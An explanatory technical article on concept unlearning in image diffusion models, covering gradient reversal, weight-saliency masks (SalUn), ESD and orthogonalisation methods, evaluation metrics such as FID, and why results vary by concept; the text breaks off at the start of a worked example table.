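# Saliency-guided and gradient-reversal unlearning for image generators, and why results differ by concept

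## Image generators and what it means to remove a concept

Concept unlearning changes a trained image generator so that it stops producing one target concept but still produces everything else. The target can be an artist's style, a celebrity's face, nudity, or an ordinary object such as a garbage truck. One technique, gradient reversal, runs training backwards on pictures of the target so that the model gets worse at producing them. Another, the weight-saliency mask, limits the change to the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that respond most strongly to the target. SalUn, a method from 2023, combines such a mask with training the model to draw something else in the target's place. Both techniques work better on some concepts than on others.

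The demand for unlearning comes from the training data. Developers collect hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web, and Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) point out in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* that these include violent, hateful and copyrighted images. CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, which documents an early version of a widely used open generator, warns that the training set contains adult material and that the model is unfit for products without further safeguards. Developers can filter prompts or finished images, but filters look for predefined patterns, as Moon and colleagues note, and users can word their prompts to get around them. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can also delete the filter, whereas unlearning changes the model's weights.

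### How a diffusion model turns a prompt into a picture

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, a network that learns to take noise out of images. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the training recipe. It takes a real image $x_0$, picks a random time step $t$ between 1 and 1,000, and mixes in a matching amount of random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

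The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so the first step barely touches the image and the last leaves almost pure noise. The network, written $\varepsilon_\theta$ with $\theta$ standing for all its weights, receives the noisy image and predicts the noise. The training loss is the squared error of that prediction, averaged over images, time steps and draws of noise:

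$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2$$

Here $c$ is the text prompt, which later models added to the original method. Many different clean images could produce the same noisy image, so the network cannot recover the exact noise. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the network instead learns the average noise given its inputs, and that this average points in the direction that removes the corruption. To make a new picture, the sampler starts from pure noise and repeatedly subtracts a little of the predicted noise until an image is left.

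The model's ability to generate trucks lies in its noise predictions at a thousand noise levels, so there is no separate set of truck pictures to delete. An unlearning method has to change those predictions for prompts about trucks and leave them unchanged otherwise.

Stable Diffusion does all this on compressed images. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues first trained a separate network to compress images and restore them, then trained the diffusion model on the compressed versions. Stable Diffusion compresses a 512-by-512-pixel image to a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers per cell, about one forty-eighth of the original data. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the network that predicts noise, a U-Net, has roughly 860 million weights, and the text encoder has another 123 million.

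The prompt gets into the U-Net through layers called cross-attention. The text encoder first turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. In each cross-attention layer, every location in the image then produces a query $Q$, and every word produces a key $K$ and a value $V$:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The product $QK^\top$ scores how well each location matches each word, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax turns each location's scores into proportions that add up to one, and the location receives the values mixed in those proportions. An image patch that is becoming a wheel can thus draw heavily on the word "truck" and hardly at all on "sunset". The prompt enters the U-Net through the weights that compute keys and values, so they are a natural place to intervene, and some unlearning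 methods change only those weights.

At generation time most systems also use classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced to make images follow their conditions more closely. During training they drop the prompt at random and substitute an empty one, $\varnothing$, so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. (For two later checkpoints of Stable Diffusion v1, the developers dropped the text 10% of the time.) The sampler then makes both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

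$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\big[\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]$$

With $w = 0$ the prompt has no effect, with $w = 1$ the sampler uses the ordinary prompted prediction, and larger values push further in the prompt's direction. Stable Diffusion users commonly set $w$ to 7.5. Ho and Salimans write $1+w$ where this formula has $w$, so their value is one lower for the same strength. Guidance matters for unlearning because it multiplies any difference the prompt still makes. If a trace of the target remains in the bracket, setting $w$ to 7.5 makes it 7.5 times larger.

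Newer generators depart from this design. The model in *Lens* (Microsoft Lens Team, 2026) replaces the U-Net with a transformer whose blocks process text and image features together. It is trained with flow matching, which is closely related to noise prediction and also minimises a squared error. However, most work on unlearning has used Stable Diffusion, as Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek (2024) observe in *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models*.

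### Gradients and update steps

Training lowers the loss by adjusting the weights, and the gradient supplies the direction. It is a list with one number per weight, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. A training step moves every weight a small distance the opposite way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta L$ is the gradient, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.001. The step changes the weight to 0.498. Training updates all the weights at once using a small batch of images, then repeats with the next batch. The first Stable Diffusion checkpoint took 431,000 such steps.

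The unlearning methods covered here modify this step. Gradient reversal changes the minus sign to a plus for pictures of the target. A mask sets the change to zero for some or most of the weights. Relabelling keeps the minus sign but trains the model to produce a different output for the target prompt.

### The retrained model as the standard of comparison

Unlearning researchers divide the training data into a forget set, which holds the images and prompts that show the target concept, and a retain set, which holds those that show what the model must still be able to produce. Strictly defined, the two sets make up the whole training set, but researchers often lack the original data and use the model itself to generate small substitutes for both.

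The cleanest way to remove a concept is to train a new model on the retain set alone. *SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) follows earlier work in treating this retrained model as the gold standard. Because it never saw the target, its behaviour shows what a model without the concept would do, and any faster method can be judged by how close it comes. When Fan and colleagues retrained a small generator without its airplane pictures and then asked it for an airplane, it produced unrelated images of decent quality, and it still generated cars, birds and horses as well as before. A method that produces static when asked for an airplane has therefore removed the concept but overshot the standard.

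Retraining a model without the target concept is expensive. CompVis put the training of Stable Diffusion v1 at 150,000 hours on A100s, a type of data-centre graphics processor, or about 24 days on the 256 processors they used. Current models need more compute. The Lens team spent 192,000 A100 hours on a model promoted for its low training cost, and *Z-Image* (2025) reports 314,000 hours on the faster H800 processor, at just under $630,000. A developer with ten separate removal requests would have to pay for retraining ten times. The developer would also first have to find every picture of the target. For garbage trucks, that would include street scenes with a truck in the background that the caption doesn't mention.

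Retraining a small model for comparison is practical. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny labelled photographs, Fan and colleagues retrained their generator for 80,000 steps, while SalUn took 1,000. They left the retrained model out of their Stable Diffusion experiments because it would have required too much computation. Results on large generators therefore usually lack the retrained model that the definition of unlearning uses as its reference point, and researchers instead test what the changed model draws when prompted.

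### Three questions about any result

The usual test of whether the target is gone is unlearning accuracy, the share of images generated from target prompts that a classifier does not recognise as the target. If a model generates 500 images for the prompt "an image of a garbage truck" and the classifier labels 10 of them as garbage trucks, unlearning accuracy is 98%. Fan and colleagues used two standard image classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos.

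The score is easy to compute but also easy to inflate, because static counts as a success, as does a truck too smeared for the classifier to recognize. Fan and colleagues suspected that poor image quality explained part of the 100% that a rival method, Erased Stable Diffusion, scored on CIFAR-10. A model that draws the target badly also scores well above zero before any removal, so a high score means little without that earlier score for comparison.

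Next comes the question of whether other concepts are intact, and here most papers report FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, devised it to compare generated images with real ones. The procedure passes both sets through Inception, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, and records 2,048 internal features for each image. It then summarises each set by the mean $m$ and covariance matrix $C$ of those features and computes

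$$\text{FID} = \|m_{\text{ref}} - m_{\text{gen}}\|^2 + \text{Tr}\,C_{\text{ref}} + \text{Tr}\,C_{\text{gen}} - 2\,\text{Tr}\sqrt{C_{\text{ref}}\,C_{\text{gen}}}$$

with "ref" for the reference images, "gen" for the generated ones, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term compares the averages, and the other three together compare the spread of the features and how they vary together. Lower is better, and identical statistics give zero. In unlearning work the generated images come from prompts for concepts that should survive.

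FID has well-documented weaknesses. The formula treats the features as Gaussian, which *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) calls inaccurate because real features are often skewed or fall into several clusters. FID also changes with the number of images and with low-level image processing, according to *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (2022), and *TRIG* (2026) cites work showing a bias that depends on the model under test. FIDs from different papers are therefore hard to compare. Even within *SalUn*, the lower values on Stable Diffusion (0.8 to 2.7, against about 11 to 17 on CIFAR-10) don't show that unlearning damaged that model less.

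FID can miss the damage unlearning does, because it averages over a broad set of images and the damage tends to fall on a few concepts close to the target. Schioppa and colleagues removed Van Gogh's style with several methods and found that two of them also damaged Vermeer's, although FID stayed close to that of the original model. They proposed giving the original and changed models the same prompt and starting noise, then measuring how different the two pictures look. Moon and colleagues instead directly tested neighbour concepts, which resemble the target but should survive. For each target, they chose the 100 dictionary words closest to it in CLIP, a model that places text and images in a shared space, and checked whether the changed model could still draw them.

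A concept that seems to have been removed can still reappear. A model may no longer draw a truck when given the plain word "truck", but still draw one when the prompt is in Spanish, when an attacker has optimised a string of odd-looking text, or when the prompt describes a truck's usual setting without naming it. Further training may also bring the concept back. Unlearning accuracy measured with one English prompt template doesn't test for any of this. Moon and colleagues tested seven methods with translated and adversarial prompts, among other things, and found that no method was best on every test.

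### Why the test cases are trucks and dogs

Few people need to remove everyday objects from an image generator. Moon and colleagues left objects out of their benchmark because they argue that a concept like "car" is too general to be a realistic target. Many experiments still focus mainly on objects because reliable classifiers can score the results and labelled datasets supply the forget and retain sets. Styles and fictional characters are harder to score. The detector that Moon and colleagues built for them was right about 83% of the time, and its errors could hide the difference between two good methods.

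Two datasets of ten classes each recur in this work, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet.

| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | airplane, automobile, ship, truck | garbage truck |
| Animals | bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse | English springer (a dog), tench (a fish) |
| Other things | none | cassette player, chain saw, church, French horn, gas pump, golf ball, parachute |

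The sorting shows that these datasets support few conclusions about kinds of concept. CIFAR-10 allows a fair comparison of vehicles with animals but contains no everyday items. Imagenette has many items, possibly including church, but only one vehicle, or two if parachute counts. Comparing across the datasets means changing the generator and the image size along with the concept. The classes also differ in how closely they resemble others in the same dataset. CIFAR-10 includes both truck and automobile, and both deer and horse, but no other Imagenette class resembles tench, so a method that ruined images of every other fish would lose no points there.

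## Gradient reversal on the target concept

Gradient reversal takes the ordinary training step and flips its sign. Write $L_f$ for the diffusion loss averaged over the forget set. The update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)$$

Most papers call this gradient ascent, because it climbs the loss that training descends. For a model that should stop drawing garbage trucks, one step goes like this:

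1. Take a small batch of garbage truck pictures with their prompts.
2. Pick a random time step for each picture and mix in the matching amount of noise.
3. Let the network predict the noise, and compute the squared error of its predictions.
4. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to every weight.
5. Add $\eta$ times the gradient to the weights, where training would subtract it.

In the earlier example, with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, the weight now moves from 0.500 to 0.502 instead of to 0.498.

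For one noisy image, the chain rule gives the gradient as $2J^{\top}(\varepsilon_\theta - \varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon_\theta - \varepsilon$ is the network's current error and the matrix $J$ describes how each number in the prediction responds to each weight. Reversal increases the error that training would reduce. Because the gradient contains the error, updates tend to get larger as the model gets worse.

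### From undoing updates to climbing the loss

The idea started as a way to undo training. If training on a picture subtracted certain gradients from the weights, adding them back should remove the picture's influence. Graves and colleagues proposed doing this literally, with a log of every training update from which the developer adds back the ones that involved the unwanted data. Thudi, Deza and colleagues (2021), in *Unrolling SGD*, derived a version for image and text classifiers that needs no log. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the standard training procedure.) They expanded $t$ training steps around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

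$$\theta_t \approx \theta_0 - \eta\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\nabla L(\theta_0;x_i) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} f(i)$$

Every gradient in the first sum uses the starting weights, so the order of the data doesn't matter. A data point $x^*$ that training visited once in each of $m$ passes, in batches of size $b$, contributes $m$ identical terms. To unlearn it, they add a single correction to the final weights:

$$\frac{\eta m}{b}\,\nabla L(\theta_0;x^*)$$

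The second sum accounts for how each step changed the weights at which all later steps computed their gradients. With a batch size of one, calculating the part that involves $x^*$ would take about as much computation as training did, so Thudi and colleagues leave it in place and estimate the resulting error. Their estimate simplifies to $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2\sigma(t-1)$ times the distance the weights travelled in training, where $\sigma$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The estimate grows with the number of steps $t$, which runs to hundreds of thousands for an image generator.

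Later papers that cite *Unrolling SGD* as the source of gradient ascent use a different procedure. *Unrolling SGD* applies a single correction of fixed size. Fan and colleagues, for example, ran reversal for five passes over the forget set and recomputed the gradient at the current weights each time. This recomputation creates the feedback that makes reversal unstable.

The gradient reversal layer comes from domain-adversarial training, which tries to make a network work equally well on two kinds of input, such as photographs and drawings. The layer sits between the part of the network that extracts features and an auxiliary classifier that predicts which kind of input the features came from. It passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the returning gradient by a negative number. As the classifier learns to tell the two kinds apart, the feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable.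 Despite the similar name, this is different from gradient-reversal unlearning, because the layer operates during training and removes no data.

### Why the loss runs away

A model with a single weight $\theta$ is enough to show the problem. Let its loss be $(\theta-a)^2$, and let training have already brought $\theta$ close to $a$. The gradient is $2(\theta-a)$, so with a step size of 0.1, an ordinary step multiplies the distance from $a$ by 0.8, and twenty steps shrink it to about 1% of its starting value. A reversed step multiplies the distance by 1.2. Twenty of those multiply it by about 38, and the loss, which is the distance squared, by about 1,470. Ordinary steps get smaller as $\theta$ approaches $a$, but reversed steps keep getting larger because the loss has no maximum.

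The cross-entropy loss that classifiers use also has no upper limit, because it is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right label, and that probability can get arbitrarily close to zero. But its gradient with respect to the network's output scores levels off, while the gradient of a squared error keeps growing with the error. In this respect, diffusion models are worse candidates for reversal than classifiers, because they are trained with squared error.

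The objective also doesn't specify what the model should draw instead. A network can predict noise wrongly in countless ways, and $L_f$ ranks them only by the size of the error. A prediction that produces static can score better than one that turns the garbage truck into a delivery van, because its error can be much larger. Nothing in the update moves the model towards what a retrained model would draw, and the weights that reversal distorts are also used for every other prompt.

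### What reversal did to real models

Fan and colleagues measured the damage in a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. For a classifier, unlearning accuracy is the share of forget-set images that it labels wrongly. Gradient reversal on one class gave an unlearning accuracy of 99.91%, compared with 100% for a retrained classifier. But accuracy fell to 38.92% on the retained training data and 38.18% on new test images, compared with 100% and 92.47% for the retrained classifier. Reversal took about eight seconds, and retraining took 42 minutes. Fine-tuning with random labels on the forget set was less thorough, at 89.33% unlearning accuracy, but left accuracy on the retained data at 99.92%.

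In a test of making a small CIFAR-10 diffusion model forget airplanes, gradient reversal also damaged its images of other classes, such as cars and birds. The evidence is sample pictures, without a score. Random relabelling applied to the whole network did similar damage in that test.

Reversal can also fail by barely changing the model. Fan and colleagues tried to make the classifier forget a random tenth of its training images. A retrained classifier got 5.24% of those images wrong, but the reversed one got only 0.69% wrong. Patel and Qiu (2025), in *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining*, report the same problem for a face classifier trained to recognize 307 people. When they removed a tenth of the identities, reversal reached an average unlearning accuracy of 12.4%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points across runs, where retraining reached 100%. When they removed half, reversal reached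 0.04%. This pattern is plausible because the gradient is small near the optimum and grows as the model moves away from it. A low learning rate therefore achieves almost nothing, and a higher one leaves little time between the first sign of forgetting and collapse.

The fullest evidence on image generators comes from *UNO* (Mandal and Gottwald, 2025), which tested reversal on three models. The two smaller ones are variational autoencoders, which learn to decode random codes into images. The first generated handwritten digits, and the target was the digit 1. Reversal removed the 1s in 0.024 seconds, the fastest time in the paper's main comparison, but FID rose from 20.7 to 612.3. Samples after 49 steps show that the other digits were gone too. The second generated faces, and reversal to remove male faces became numerically unstable and left white images. The third was a 675-million-weight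 diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet. Mandal and Gottwald state that reversal also caused catastrophic forgetting there, the loss of abilities far beyond the target, but they give no figures.

### Adding a retain loss

The obvious repair is to keep training on the retain set at the same time. Write $L_r$ for the loss on that set and $\lambda$ for the weight on forgetting. The combined objective, which the method should make as small as possible, is

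$$L_r(\theta) - \lambda L_f(\theta)$$

In the one-weight model, suppose the best value is 0 for the retained data and 1 for the target, so the objective is $\theta^2-\lambda(\theta-1)^2$. For $\lambda$ below 1, it has a minimum at $-\lambda/(1-\lambda)$. The weight settles at −1 with $\lambda=0.5$ and at −9 with $\lambda=0.9$, far from the value that suits the retained data. At $\lambda=1$ or above, there is no minimum and the weight diverges as before. A real network has millions of weights, and in some directions the retain loss is nearly flat while the forget loss is not. In those directions, even a small $\lambda$ can make the weights diverge, which does no harm at first but can damage other images once the weights have moved far enough.

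Mandal and Gottwald note that choosing $\lambda$ is hard, partly because the forget set is often much smaller than the retain set. They tested a variant that alternates one reversed step on the target with one ordinary step on retained data. On digits, FID still rose to 266.9. The face generator again produced white images, and the diffusion transformer again suffered catastrophic forgetting. They used one learning rate per dataset in these comparisons, so the results don't rule out that a gentler setting would work.

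### Gradient surgery and orthogonalisation

Gradient surgery removes the part of the reversed step that would hurt the retained images. Let $g_f$ and $g_r$ be the ordinary loss gradients on the forget and retain sets. After a small step $\eta v$, the retain loss changes by approximately $\eta\,g_r\cdot v$. For plain reversal $v=g_f$, so when the two gradients point in similar directions, raising the loss on trucks also raises it on everything else. To prevent this, subtract just enough of $g_r$ to make the step perpendicular to it. Setting $v=g_f-c\,g_r$ and requiring $g_r\cdot v=0$ gives

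$$c=\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_r\cdot g_r},\qquad v = g_f-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_r\cdot g_r}\,g_r$$

The step still raises the forget loss, by about $\eta\,\|g_f\|^2\sin^2\vartheta$, where $\vartheta$ is the angle between the gradients for target and neighbour. The more alike these gradients are, the less forgetting the step achieves. For two breeds of retriever, Mandal and Gottwald measured a cosine of about 0.8 before unlearning. The sine squared is then 0.36, so surgery would discard 64% of the forgetting that the plain step achieves.

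Bae and colleagues proposed this form of gradient surgery for generators in 2023. The protection is only approximate, since it holds for very small steps and for the batch of retained images that supplied $g_r$. The method also still increases a loss that has no upper bound. In Mandal and Gottwald's digit test, it ruined the model within 53 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. At a rate a hundred times smaller, the model still produced digits after 530 steps, but they looked noticeably different from the original model's.

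Mandal and Gottwald therefore turned the projection around. Their version descends the retain loss and removes the part of that step that lies along $g_f$:

$$\bar g_r = g_r-\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{g_f\cdot g_f}\,g_f,\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\bar g_r$$

To a first approximation, the forget loss doesn't change, so this is no longer gradient reversal. The model forgets because it trains on everything except the target, while the projection stops it from relearning the target. The method was stable but slow.

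To speed it up they added a penalty that pushes the two gradients towards a right angle. The method, unlearning via orthogonalisation (UNO), minimises

$$L_{\text{UNO}} = L_r + \beta\cos^2\vartheta,\qquad \cos\vartheta=\frac{g_r\cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|\,\|g_f\|}$$

The penalty is zero when the gradients are perpendicular. Differentiating it brings in second derivatives, the matrices $H_r$ and $H_f$ that describe how each gradient changes as the weights move:

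$$\nabla\cos^2\vartheta = \frac{2\,g_r\cdot g_f}{\|g_r\|^2\|g_f\|^2}\,\big[H_r\,\bar g_f+H_f\,\bar g_r\big]$$

Here $\bar g_f$ is the same vector as $v$ above, so both surgery projections appear in the result. The matrices have one entry for every pair of weights, which would make them far too large to store. The method uses only their products with a vector, and each product takes a small multiple of the compute for one pass through the network. A second version, UNO-S, alternates this step with the retain-side surgery step.

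| | FID, digits | Seconds to remove 1s | FID, faces | Seconds to remove male faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.7 | – | 166.3 | – |
| Reversal | 612.3 | 0.024 | white images | – |
| Reversal alternating with retain training | 266.9 | 0.025 | white images | – |
| Retain-side surgery | 23.0 | 1.016 | 176.0 | goal not reached |
| UNO | 21.8 | 0.055 | 174.3 | 0.527 |
| UNO-S | 21.8 | 0.041 | 177.1 | 0.283 |

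The times are measured until at most 2% of generated images show the target. The two FID columns use different feature networks, so FID values are comparable only within a column. Surgery had reduced male faces from 29% in the original model to about 4% when it reached its limit of 659 steps, while UNO and UNO-S needed no more than five steps on average.

Neither UNO's objective nor gradient reversal's specifies a replacement, but UNO's retain loss limits the model to things it can still draw. The 1s mostly turned into 8s, apparently because the region for 1 in that generator's code space shares its longest border with the region for 8. However, these are small models with clean classes. On the diffusion transformer, Mandal and Gottwald tested UNO only for replacing one class with another, which gives it a fixed target that plain removal lacks.

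Other researchers have arrived at the same projection. *Learning to Unlearn for Robust Machine Unlearning* (2024) removes the conflicting component from the forgetting gradient and notes that simply adding the two gradients can let one cancel the other. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) deals with removal requests that arrive one after another, and includes a gradient-projection regulariser by Lee and colleagues among its comparison methods.

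### Looking one step ahead

Patel and Qiu deal with the conflict without computing a projection. Their method takes a trial training step on the retained data, $\theta'=\theta-\alpha g_r$, and evaluates the forget loss at the trial weights. With reversal as the forgetting rule, the objective is $L_r(\theta)-L_f(\theta')$. For a small $\alpha$ it expands to

$$L_r(\theta)-L_f(\theta-\alpha g_r)\;\approx\;L_r(\theta)-L_f(\theta)+\alpha\,g_f\cdot g_r$$

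The last term arises without being added explicitly. Minimizing it pushes the two ordinary gradients in opposite directions, so a step that improves the retained images makes the target worse. UNO's penalty is lowest when the gradients are perpendicular, whereas this term keeps decreasing as they turn further apart. An $\alpha$ of 0.01 worked best. Larger values made the process unstable, and very small ones reduced it to a plain sum of losses.

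Their face classifier experiments compare the look-ahead objective with that plain sum. When they removed a tenth of the identities, the two did equally well, with 99.97% accuracy on the retained training data. When they removed half, accuracy with the plain sum fell to 68.10% on the retained training data and 45.18% on new images of the remaining people, compared with 99.97% and 91.64% for the look-ahead version. Unlearning accuracy was at least 99.75% for both. So an ordinary retain loss can be enough for a small request, but conflict between the gradients becomes harmful as the forget set grows.

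The result can't be extended to reversal in image generators, because Patel and Qiu used reversal only in their classifiers. For diffusion models, they used SalUn's relabelling and weight mask. On Imagenette, their method averaged 99.96% unlearning accuracy and an FID of 0.98, compared with 99.82% and 1.22 for SalUn. These modest gains suggest that the look-ahead step also helps relabelling.

### Negative guidance, which has a fixed target

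Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023), keeps the minus sign in the update and reverses a direction in the model's output. The method makes a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, and uses it to construct the answer that the edited model should learn. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) writes out the loss, here with $s$ for the strength of the reversal:

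$$L_{\text{ESD}}=\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\Big(\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)-s\big[\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big]\Big)\Big\|^2$$

The term in square brackets also appears in classifier-free guidance. It is the change in predicted noise when the model is conditioned on the word "truck". ESD subtracts a multiple of this term instead of adding it, so the target is the guidance formula with $w=-s$. Training needs the concept's name but no pictures, since the model can generate its own noisy inputs.

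The frozen copy never changes, so the target for a given noisy image and time step is fixed. The loss cannot fall below zero, and the steps shrink as it gets close. In the one-weight model, ESD corresponds to picking a new value on the far side of $a$ and descending towards it, so each step multiplies the remaining distance to that value by 0.8. In Mandal and Gottwald's experiments on the diffusion transformer that collapsed under both forms of reversal, ESD left FID at 11.6 with $s=1$ and 13.1 with $s=3$, close to the original 12.7.

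A fixed target prevents divergence, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible picture. Suppose the edited model has learned its target perfectly with $s=1$ and its prediction for the empty prompt hasn't changed. Sampling at the common guidance setting of 7.5 then multiplies the reversed difference by 7.5, so the sampler steers as hard away from trucks as the original model steered towards them. The formula specifies a direction to avoid, and what the sampler produces instead depends on the concept. *All but One* (2023) criticises ESD for replacing the erased concept with completely unrelated content and for disturbing the layout and meaning of other pictures. *CRCE* (2025) objects that the loss ignores how other concepts relate to the target. The loss has no retain term, so only the choice of weights and the length of training protect neighbouring concepts.

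The usual way to limit that damage is to change fewer weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, and suits targets that users ask for by name, such as an artist's style. Gandikota and colleagues ran it for styles with $s=1$, 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.00001. ESD-u trains the other layers and targets content, such as nudity, that can appear whatever the prompt. *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that ESD-x largely preserves the remaining concepts, while ESD-u can degrade them badly. ESD remains a standard baseline in 2026. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for the flow-matching models that have begun to replace Stable Diffusion's design.

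### Reversing only some time steps or frequencies

All the methods so far treat the thousand noise levels alike, although the model determines the picture's broad content at the noisiest levels and fills in texture at the cleanest. Park and Park (2025), in *Not Every Time and Frequency Need to Be Forgotten in Diffusion Unlearning*, argue that reversing gradients equally at every level is inefficient and ruins detail. They study the removal of individual training images, such as one person's photograph, which is a different task from removing a concept.

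Park and Park's first change is to draw the time steps for reversal from a chosen interval. They tested this on a small model of a two-dimensional "half-moon" dataset, with interval boundaries near steps 250 and 750. Reversal on only the cleanest steps didn't remove the data points and damaged the rest. The middle steps worked best for removing individual points, and the noisiest steps worked best for removing content that the prompt controls. In Stable Diffusion, the difference between the prompted and unprompted predictions for memorised images also peaked at the noisiest steps, so they recommend reversal there when a prompt drives the generation.

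The second change removes high spatial frequencies from the prediction error, because over-forgotten images have too much energy at those frequencies, visible as fine grain. Park and Park apply a Fourier transform to the error, discard frequencies above a cut-off, transform the rest back and compute the reversed loss on the result. The network still receives the complete noisy image, but reversal no longer rewards errors in fine detail. They report that selecting by time and frequency improved both forgetting and image quality. These changes restrict where the damage can occur but do not remove its cause, because the filtered loss still has no upper limit.

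Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process*, give nearly the opposite advice about time steps. They ran ESD on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and varied the part of the denoising process that it trained:

| Steps trained | Unlearning accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|
| All | 88.2% | 15.4 |
| Noisiest 70% | 90.4% | 69.7 |
| Cleanest 70% | 85.9% | 15.2 |

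They conclude that changes at the noisiest steps destroy the picture's basic structure before the concept has emerged, and that unlearning should keep to later stages of denoising. That explanation is incomplete, because training on all steps (first row) includes the noisiest ones, and FID stayed at 15.4. The collapse came only when ESD trained the noisy steps and left out the cleanest 30%. One possibility is that the edited steps then produce partly denoised images unlike any the model has learned to complete in the unedited steps.

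The disagreement may also come from differences between the tasks. A memorised photograph is tied to one prompt, whose influence peaks early in generation, while a concept such as "truck" involves both an overall shape and details that appear later. Zhang and colleagues find that the best range of steps varies from concept to concept, so a range tuned on one target may be wrong for another.

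## Weight-saliency masks and the SalUn method

Fan and colleagues introduced the weight-saliency mask with SalUn, short for saliency unlearning, in October 2023 and presented the method at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. The name comes from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classifier's answer, and SalUn applies the same idea to weights.

Fan and colleagues expected this to work because large networks appear to be partly modular, so developers can update some groups of weights without disturbing the rest. An earlier method, $\ell_1$-sparse unlearning, used a related idea and pushed many weights to zero during unlearning. When Fan and colleagues tested it on a small diffusion model, it failed to remove airplanes. Sparse models can also perform worse in general. SalUn instead leaves the frozen weights at their trained values.

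### Building the mask

The mask starts from the ordinary diffusion loss on the forget set, $L_f$, which is also the loss that gradient reversal climbs. SalUn computes its gradient once, at the original weights $\theta_o$:

$$g = \nabla_\theta L_f(\theta)\,\big|_{\theta=\theta_o}$$

The gradient is an average over the target images, the time steps and the draws of noise. Each weight $i$ then gets a one or a zero, depending on whether the absolute value of its gradient reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

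$$m_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |g_i| \ge \gamma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Taking the absolute value ignores the gradient's sign, because a weight with a gradient of −1.2 affects the loss more than one with +0.9. By default $\gamma$ is the median, so half the weights, about 430 million in Stable Diffusion's U-Net, can still be updated. Fan and colleagues call it the median of the gradient vector, but only the median of the absolute values gives an even split, and *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) uses that definition when describing SalUn's mask.

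The mask depends only on how the gradients rank against each other. In a well-trained model, the gradients on familiar pictures are small, but they can still be ranked. However, small average gradients are noisy, so the ranking could partly reflect which pictures and noise draws were averaged.

SalUn also averages gradients before taking absolute values, so opposite gradients cancel. If a weight's gradient is +5 on one truck photo and −5 on another, the average is zero and SalUn freezes the weight, although it matters to both photos. Averaging the squared gradients (the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix) avoids this. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) compared the two kinds of mask in classifiers, with half the weights free in each. The masks' overlap was 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with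 100 classes), where identical masks would score 1 and two random halves about 0.33. Cancellation therefore changed the choice for few weights in these classifiers.

### Training only the free weights

If unlearning would change the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the mask lets through only part of that change. Fan and colleagues write the unlearned model as

$$\theta_u = m\odot(\theta_o+\Delta\theta) + (1-m)\odot\theta_o$$

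where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. This simplifies to $\theta_o + m\odot\Delta\theta$. In training, it means multiplying the gradient by the mask before each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta)\big)$$

The training loss $L_{\text{train}}$ can differ from the loss used to build the mask. SalUn builds its mask from the gradient that gradient reversal would follow, but by default it trains with relabelling plus a retain loss, so it does not use gradient reversal.

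Here is one step for a model with eight weights, using made-up gradients and a learning rate of 0.01:

| Weight | Start | Forget-set gradient | Absolute value | Mask | Training gradient | After one step |
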